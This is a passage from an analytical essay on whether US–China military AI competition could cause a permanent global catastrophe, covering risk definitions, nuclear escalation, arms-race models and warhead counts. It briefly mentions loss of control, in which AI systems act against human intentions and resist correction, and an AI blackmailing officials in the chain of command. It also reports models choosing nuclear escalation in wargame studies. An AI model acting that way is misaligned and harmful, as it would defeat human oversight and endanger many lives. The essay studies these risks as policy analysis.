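# Could military competition in advanced AI cause a terminal, global and persistent catastrophe?

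## What the three criteria mean and what they are applied to

Military AI competition is rivalry between states for military power gained through artificial intelligence. It covers systems that armed forces already use, such as software that searches an enemy's networks for weaknesses. It also covers the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, or AGI) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds skilled humans at those tasks). The United States and China are the main competitors.

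It is an open question whether military competition in advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that is terminal, global and persistent at once. A terminal harm kills its victims or permanently cripples them. A global harm reaches all or nearly all of humanity, including states that took no part in the conflict. A persistent harm lasts for many generations because nothing reverses it.

### Scope and intensity

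Two of these terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each one. Probability was a further dimension, which he laid over the other two. Three classes of scope and two of intensity give six cells, with an example or a name in each:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
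|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counted even a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from either. "Terminal" harms include those that leave the victim "irreversibly crippled", as well as death. Examples are severe brain injury or a life sentence in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people. The last cell of the grid holds the existential risks, which would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

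Under this scheme, only some nuclear wars could count as both global and terminal. Bostrom judged that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, although it could be terminal for the cities attacked.

In their 2008 introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković added a class to the scope axis for harms that reach later generations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom separated harms to some later generations from harms to all or almost all of them.

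### Why persistence needs a test of its own

Bostrom's 2002 grid has no axis for duration. Duration enters through the word "irreversibly", as part of what makes a harm terminal. Writing about the Cold War, Bostrom judged that the consequences of an all-out nuclear war might have been "persistent enough to qualify as global and terminal", so he treated persistence as a condition for belonging in that category. The three criteria are therefore a working combination, not Bostrom's own scheme. They keep his two axes and make permanence a separate question.

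Persistence is assessed separately because the severity of a catastrophe is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population took about two centuries to recover. Hiroshima had more inhabitants at the end of the 1950s than before the bomb. The harm was terminal for those who died, but their societies recovered. Conversely, a government that killed comparatively few people might never end if it could detect and crush all future opposition.

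The depth and length of a catastrophe also require different evidence. Estimating how many people a war would kill requires data on weapons, targets, climate and food, while estimating whether the survivors would recover requires evidence about knowledge, institutions, resources and possible obstacles to recovery. A writer who uses one word for both depth and length can prove only the easier claim and leave readers believing that both have been proved.

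When the criteria are applied to humanity as a whole, extinction meets all three, so there is no need to examine them separately. Catastrophes short of extinction can meet some of the criteria but not others, and most of the disagreement is about these cases.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave it three forms, which are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation falls everywhere and never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form from which it cannot escape. These last two forms count as existential only because they are permanent. A collapse that lasted three centuries or a tyranny that lasted one would not meet Ord's definition, however much misery it caused.

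Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that definitions of this kind assume a contested ideal of the future. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the objection some support, since it counts as an existential disaster any future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation that has grown far beyond present human limits. Someone who does not want such a civilisation would see no disaster there. Ord's definition supplies an answer, because it treats humanity's potential as the whole range of futures still open to it, and a person can regret losing nearly all of them without preferring any one. That answer is weak in borderline cases, such as a decent, stable world that never again builds advanced technology. It is strong enough for the outcomes that people fear from military competition, because extinction, permanent ruin and permanent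 tyranny count as enormous losses on almost any view of what makes a future good.

### A rivalry, a war and what comes after

The three criteria apply to the state of the world after a military competition, not to the competition itself or to any war that results. A competition is a process in which states spend, recruit, test, spy and deploy over many years. A war is an event that this process may or may not lead to. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, competed for some four decades without fighting each other directly. An AI race could also lead to catastrophe without a war, if the competitors lose control of what they build.

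People arguing about AI races often use evidence about one of these levels to support a claim about another. For example, a great war could be terminal for its victims even if competition does not make it likely, and competition could make war more likely even if the damage would not last.

Something like the competition itself is usually called a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% if the war happens and 1% if it does not. The total chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. Halving the chance of war would lower the total to 1.4%. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the total existential risk over the following century was about one in six, and that perhaps a tenth of it, or between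 one and two percentage points, was due to great-power war.

A more detailed model of great-power conflict has to follow several paths to harm. Tension alone can do harm by wrecking cooperation on other dangers and speeding up the development of dangerous weapons. War can kill directly. Its aftermath can leave a winner in permanent control, or a damaged civilisation vulnerable to the next disaster. For each path, modellers guess how likely it is that someone invents a new weapon, that someone then uses it, and that its use ends in catastrophe. They do this once for a world with a great war and once for a world without one. These chains of guesses are very useful for making assumptions visible, but they leave out feedback, since new weapons raise tension and tension speeds up new weapons. Where one path supplies most of the total risk, a tenfold error in one guess also throws the answer off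 by nearly tenfold. Even the direction of an effect can be unclear, because frightened states build defences as well as weapons.

AI fits this pattern well before it reaches human level. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes an "AI cold war dynamic" that could make physical conflict between the states involved more likely and divert resources from other problems, including existential risks. The paper presents this as conceivable and gives no estimate. It adds that merely believing there is a contest against a hostile system could strengthen the sense of an arms race.

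### The competition in late 2026

The US military is adopting frontier AI quickly and with a good deal of confusion. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 the US Air Force warned its largest contractors to remove every product of the AI company Anthropic from weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, the contractors learned they could disregard the order for now. The episode stemmed from a public feud between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over the limits the company wanted to place on military use. The National Security Agency had meanwhile kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its officials argued they needed the model to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems, and current and former officials described tests of whether it could break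 into well-protected foreign networks.

China's armed forces have similar ambitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to speed up military decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the label VOA now uses for AI generally.) In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Other states also matter, especially Russia, because it still has a nuclear arsenal large enough for an all-out war.

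A defence budget is a poor gauge of how hard a country is competing in advanced AI, because most of the money is private. Frontier companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in systems that an army or an intelligence service can later buy. Direct military spending on AI looks modest by the older measure of an arms race, which is steep growth in military budgets on both sides. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while its total request for 2024 was above $800 billion.

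Those companies are trying to build AGI, but definitions of it vary. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) uses a common one, intelligence that equals or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans. A lower bar makes it easier to announce that AGI has arrived, as a few writers already have. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the aggregate estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters have since moved their estimates to within a decade.

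States have a military interest in AGI because the first country to use it for AI research might quickly pull ahead of its rivals. AI that can do AI research could help build better AI, which would then be better at the research. Strategists call a lead large enough to dominate every other country a decisive strategic advantage. It is uncertain whether any country could gain such a lead, but people in power have acted on the idea. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

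### Is China racing at all?

Scholars disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. They argue about whether Chinese policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading Chinese laboratories think it is feasible and near, and whether investors are funding it. These questions can have different answers, since a laboratory could hope to build AGI while the government wants better factories.

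The sceptics have the more direct evidence about the government's intentions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most influential policy advisers there doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the top leaders have not made it a national target. Beijing wants firms across the economy to adopt AI, as part of a move away from growth through cheap exports. On their account, American companies are the ones racing to AGI, and they invoke China when they lobby against regulation. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, writing in Transformer, found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the government's AI+ plan of August 2025. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general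 AI. The government also had not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to reach AGI quickly would require.

Others read the same state differently. Hannas and his co-authors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat it as confirmed that the two countries are racing to build AGI, and they count China's national government among those who want it. Their evidence is the work of Chinese institutions. In Wuhan in 2021, Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second group, led by Peking University, is building a simulator of a whole society there, based on the theory that AI must learn by acting in an environment. China's main science funder has included such work in its guide for AGI research. China Brief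 (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, goes further and describes AGI as written into China's modernisation plans, citing a ministry meeting in June 2025 and the AI+ plan.

The two camps thus cite the same document for opposite conclusions. If the AI+ plan never mentions AGI, readers have to infer that AGI is its goal from what it says about frontier models and long-term milestones. That inference may be fair, but it is weaker evidence than a stated aim. The Wuhan evidence is solid and shows that some Chinese institutes have state money and AGI as their declared purpose. It does not show a crash programme, and the scale is evidence against one. The city's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, about what 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips would deliver if both figures use the same 16-bit arithmetic. The city as a whole, however, expected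 30 exaflops in 2025, seventy-five times as much. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a middle position, that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a China scholar at Brookings, lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) tentatively side with the sceptics. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. However, China's public conduct would look much the same if it had a secret programme, at least at first. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, given how often it has loosened its own limits on chip exports to China.

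The record up to autumn 2026 suggests that China is more likely funding AGI research as one project among several than racing to build AGI. Belief in a race could change that, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join in if the American account of a race takes hold. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Chinese models have kept trailing American ones in evaluations, yet nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is enough, fear of China can drive the competition regardless of what China does.

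Much of the danger does not depend on who is right in this dispute. Two armies that automate their decisions can go to war by accident even if neither is interested in AGI, and American companies can lose control of their systems while racing only each other. The dispute matters most for how likely it is that a single winner would come to rule the world, and for whether China would be willing to join an agreement to slow down.

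### How yearly odds build up

Because the competition is a process, the danger in any single year tells only part of the story. Call the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before, the annual hazard, and write it as *r*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*. If the hazard stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those years is

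1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A government could reasonably ignore that risk for one term of office, even though the catastrophe is more likely than not to happen within a lifetime.

The formula's result depends heavily on the hazard staying constant. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the total risk over a century is only about 18%, and later centuries add almost nothing. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That holds if the yearly hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, but it need not hold if people can keep reducing the hazard. With AI, the hazard could just as easily rise as systems grow more powerful and leaders have less time to decide.

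### Four routes to catastrophe

The competition could produce such a catastrophe by four main routes, each uncertain for a different reason. The most familiar is nuclear war. States already have the weapons, but it is uncertain whether the damage would reach everyone, chiefly through the climate cooling known as nuclear winter, and whether the survivors would rebuild. AI might also help create new weapons, particularly biological ones, though it is unclear whether any could do more damage than nuclear arsenals. The third route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and humans can no longer correct them. A severe case could meet all three criteria, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely it is. The fourth, permanent domination by a winner, might kill far fewer people than the others. It would count only if the victor's rule crippled humanity's prospects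 and nobody could ever end it.

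## How military AI competition could start a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the most direct route from an AI competition to a global catastrophe, and AI can raise the risk even if no government puts a machine in charge of its arsenal. It can leave leaders less time to judge a warning, make their weapons look easier to destroy, cause both sides to misjudge who would win, or lead one side to believe it must stop a rival before it is too late. Several of these effects could occur in the same crisis.

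Some routes to nuclear war do not require anyone to want one. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) distinguishes intentional escalation, in which a state knowingly escalates a conflict because it expects to gain, from several unintended kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when leaders act on wrong information. It is catalytic when a third party provokes two others into fighting, for instance by attacking one side's nuclear command system. It is accidental when human and machine failures combine to launch weapons without a deliberate, properly informed decision.

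### Who would decide to launch

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union came close to automating its nuclear retaliation. It built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which officers could switch on during a crisis. If the sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and the system lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal more or less automatically. Maas and colleagues note that a few human operators were still part of the launch process.

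By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026): the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers their command system, though "automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. The unpublished agreement that Scott Bessent described would extend human involvement to all military decisions.

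Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks leaders give up nothing by making these promises. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argued that no government will delegate the launch decision anyway. In his view, politicians will not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less willing to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. AI also has little to do in nuclear targeting, because most plans aim at large targets chosen long ago, whereas conventional war involves a constant search for small, moving ones. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could feed it false inputs. Singer cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

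This is convincing for Washington and Beijing, but less so for a state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war. Soviet planners built Perimeter to solve that problem. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Authorizing a launch is also only the last step, and a president who keeps that authority can still depend on software for everything he or she knows about the attack.

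### Less time to doubt a warning

In 1983 a computer system reported to a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm because the technicians could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes, and because it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five (World Economic Forum, 2018).

Petrov had a few minutes to check the computer's report against other evidence and common sense. Competition can shorten that time. For example, one armed force might adopt AI to sort its sensor data because human analysts cannot keep up. Its commanders then understand events sooner and plan to act sooner. The rival concludes that it has less time to respond and speeds up too, which leaves both sides with faster systems but no more time to think.

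New weapons further shorten the time leaders have to respond. Singer says that they traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to under ten. AI-enabled guidance helps these weapons manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later, though they are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. Countries without good satellites probably lose the most time, since infrared satellites can see the rocket that launches a glider. Leaders under this kind of pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

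A promise to keep humans in control does not address this problem. A nuclear specialist at RAND, quoted by the World Economic Forum, expected that leaders who think they will lose if they hesitate could get "itchier trigger fingers", even with humans formally in control. Maas and colleagues point out that an adversary's AI can put leaders under pressure before anyone has deployed it, if those leaders think it works.

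Maas and colleagues think AI could raise nuclear risk in six ways, three of which lie outside the nuclear command system. AI may fail in something the command system depends on, such as the electricity grid or the computers that supply intelligence. It can flood the public and the government with convincing falsehoods during a crisis. It can also help an attacker break into command networks, and the victim may not be able to tell quickly who did it or whether the intruder was targeting conventional or nuclear forces. Extra automatic safeguards do not reliably prevent these problems, because they make the system more complex and encourage operators to trust the machine over their own judgement.

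Better software might recognise a false alarm that would fool a tired officer. But operators of a system that is nearly always right get less and less practice in doubting it, so they are less likely to challenge its rare errors.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Even if leaders keep the final decision, their staffs may use language models to draft assessments and options, so researchers have tested what the models recommend. In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run fictional nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons, and the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

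*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes a longer and more demanding tournament at King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One power was ahead in technology and the other in conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

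On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to thermonuclear launch, but the models saw only verbal descriptions, without numbers showing which actions were more extreme. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and informed only that model.

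Nuclear weapons featured in nearly every game (95%, according to Singer, which would be 20 of the 21). Payne calls strategic nuclear attack rare, so most of the nuclear use was probably on a smaller scale. No model ever gave in or withdrew, however badly it was doing, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts sped up when both sides had credible reputations. Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline.

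Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the team varied by country and wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8% of answers (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23% (GLM, also Chinese). Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also chose not to escalate most often, in 58%.

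Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counts every game with even one nuclear strike, and the games averaged about 16 turns with two choices per turn. If every choice were independent, a 9% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in about 95% of games (1 − 0.91^32 ≈ 0.95), and even Gemini's 1.9% would lead to it in 46%. Choices in a crisis depend on one another, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly small rates add up.

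Neither study can predict what a government would do. The models faced no real losses. Every game in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, whereas real leaders often settle for less than victory, and the tournament had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

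The experiments are more informative about models as advisers. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an official who asked the same question twice could easily get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. In another study in their review, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A junior officer who words the question could therefore influence which options reach a president without either of them noticing.

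### Weapons that no longer look safe

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability removes most of an enemy's temptation to strike first. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because they are hard to find. AI might make them easier to find by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals, or by steering cheap naval drones that follow submarines. Better missile defence could also weaken a second-strike capability, since it would only have to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

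In a crisis, the stronger side might think it could destroy the other's weapons before they left the ground. The weaker side, afraid of losing its weapons, would have a reason to use them early. Each would know what the other was thinking, which would make waiting more dangerous for both. Maas and colleagues add that drones sent only to watch nuclear forces could look like preparation for an attack.

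James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, does not expect AI to make a disarming strike safe, as he explains in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

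The defender can also respond. Fearon's list includes decoys, movements chosen by coin flip, and command computers disconnected from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

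Fearon's case is strong because much of it depends on randomness and missing information, and greater intelligence does not make random outcomes predictable. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

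The countermeasures are also dangerous. Missiles that need no contact after launch are harder to hack, but they can't be called back. Bombs hidden in an enemy's country would be a constant source of panic. Countermeasures also take time to build, and a rival might make a breakthrough before they are ready. Fearon himself thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. That fear could cause a war if leaders believed their weapons were vulnerable, even if they were wrong.

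### Strength that nobody can count

A state can roughly count a rival's missiles and submarines. It can also estimate how much computing power the rival has, but not how well the rival's AI systems would fight. Test scores are a poor guide to battlefield performance. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks.

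Uncertainty of this kind can cause a war that neither side would have chosen with better information. For example, suppose two states, A and B, are in a dispute over something worth 100 points to each, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. If both believe A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 points from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is then at least as good as war for both. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 points from war, and no division of 100 points gives both of them 60.

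In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained that states often cannot settle disagreements about their relative strength by sharing information, because each has private information about its own strength and good reasons to misrepresent it. AI makes this worse, because a state that proves it can break into an enemy's network also shows the enemy what to repair. Exaggeration is also common in arms races. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s. Belief in these Soviet leads, which turned out to be mythical, contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

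Uncertainty can also make armies more cautious. Fearon argues that if every army suspects that someone has tampered with its systems, each will be less sure that a complex attack would work, which could make war slightly less likely. This effect depends on both sides having roughly equal doubts.

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the argument about uncertainty in a different direction. She argues that the long, uncertain approach to AGI is the most dangerous time, so getting there faster and more openly could be safer. Leaders could use AGI to simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how the other side might interpret them. If rivals used similar tools, they might come to expect similar things, and fewer crises would start from misread signals.

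Most of this depends on Kreps's assumption that governments could follow each other's progress, for example through published evaluations and the scale of training. She acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and military rivals have especially strong reasons to keep secrets. Fearon points out that it would also be hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts of war were any good, because there are no real cases to test them on. Two governments with similar tools might make the same mistake. Kreps's more modest proposals, such as tracking computing power and energy use, look more achievable than a shared simulator and would still reduce some of the guesswork.

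### When waiting looks worse than fighting

States that agree on the balance of power can also go to war if they expect it to shift. Fearon (1995) calls this a commitment problem. In the same dispute over 100 points, war still takes 10 points from each side. A has a 60% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 50 points to A.

A then learns that B is close to an AI breakthrough that will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. After the breakthrough, war would be worth 20 − 10 = 10 points to A and 80 − 10 = 70 to B, so B would never let A keep more than 30. B can promise today, even sincerely, that A may have 60 points forever, but A knows that nothing will force B to keep the promise once B is stronger. A can get 50 points by fighting now or at most 30 by waiting, so it attacks, although both would be better off if B could bind itself to the deal.

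In general, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the breakthrough, and the costs of war *c* are fractions of what is at stake, A prefers to fight now when

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ.

Here the shift in power is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.2. The formula leaves out any compensation B could give A before the breakthrough, which would make war less attractive. It also assumes that A is certain the breakthrough is coming. If A's position would otherwise stay the same, waiting could be worth up to 70 points to A without a breakthrough and up to 30 with one. On those best-case figures, A should attack only if it thinks the breakthrough is more likely than not.

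A nuclear war could do each state far more harm than the thing in dispute is worth. This is the main reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not end the rival's programme. But they think a government might still risk nuclear war, as Kennedy's did over Cuba, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

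Fearon now disputes the left-hand side too. If AI cannot take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, a rival's breakthrough does not reduce that power's security from 60% to 20% or anything like it. North Korea is far weaker than the United States by every conventional measure, but its nuclear weapons protect it quite well against invasion. His reply is persuasive about conquest but less likely to reassure a government that fears losing its economic position or its influence over its neighbours. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, and frightened leaders may not believe Fearon. AI might ease the commitment problem by giving states a way to make binding promises, but nobody has shown how that would work.

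These fears are most likely to combine over Taiwan. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could fight over it even without an AI race. A crisis there might begin with a blockade. China would have a strong reason to disable American bases and ships early, and the United States would have a strong reason to hit Chinese missiles and command networks. AI would speed up targeting on both sides. Some Chinese missile forces have both conventional and nuclear roles, so China could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces. Neither country could capture the other's capital. Fearon compares this kind of conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side losing the conventional fight has a reason to bid higher.

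### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep AI competition stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would be deterred from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. They think the AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They recommend that governments make the situation more predictable, for instance by making the steps of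 escalation clear and keeping data centres away from cities.

Nuclear deterrence is a weak comparison because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. A state would have to decide how much progress justified sabotage while knowing little about how far its rival had got. It might act too early and attack normal business, or wait until after the breakthrough.

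Sabotage might also fail. An attacker can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would stop a determined programme. The scheme also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, whereas Mueller discusses how states could avert attacks by hardening and concealing their facilities. A government that expects sabotage will probably do this, and its rivals will then know even less about what it is building.

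Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine because the attacker loses little by it and can deny involvement. For the same reason it may be a poor deterrent. A form of attack with smaller losses for the attacker lowers the right-hand side of Fearon's inequality and makes acting early more attractive. Whether the conflict then stops at sabotage depends on the victim, which may not know who did it or whether the same intruder has also reached its nuclear command system.

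## How much a nuclear war could destroy

A destructive ceiling is an upper limit on the harm that a kind of weapon or war can do. If nuclear war has a ceiling well short of extinction, a nuclear war that grew out of AI competition could kill billions of people and still leave survivors to rebuild. Without such a ceiling, it could cause human extinction, a catastrophe both global and terminal.

The destruction from a nuclear war might be limited by the size of the arsenals, the physics of explosions and smoke, the aims of the belligerents, or the number and spread of the people they would have to kill. Some of these limits are firmer than others. A government cannot fire warheads it does not have, but it can build more within a few years and change its targets much faster.

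### The arsenals

At the start of 2026, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), at the Federation of American Scientists, give the same totals but put the number deployed at 3,912. Kristensen and Korda also wrote *World nuclear forces*, so the two counts are not independent. Both are estimates, because governments keep the exact numbers secret.

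The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction. The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths. It is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to start entering stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled soon. China's arsenal grew from 600 to as many as 620 warheads in 2025.

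Blast alone could not reach everyone. Suppose all 12,187 warheads exploded over land with a force of 100 kilotons each, nearly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If each wrecked most ordinary houses within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres, together they would devastate about 345,000 square kilometres. That is slightly smaller than Germany and about 0.2% of the world's land. The share of people killed would be much larger, because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, but billions of people live far from any likely target.

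A country fighting a nuclear war would probably use only part of its arsenal. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged it more plausible that a country would use around half of its arsenal than all of it, as some earlier studies had assumed. The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies to model: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a more moderate exchange of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation.

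A nuclear war could therefore become global only through effects that spread beyond the targets. Radioactive fallout does this to some extent, and so would the collapse of trade, but the largest estimates of deaths depend on smoke.

### From burning cities to famine

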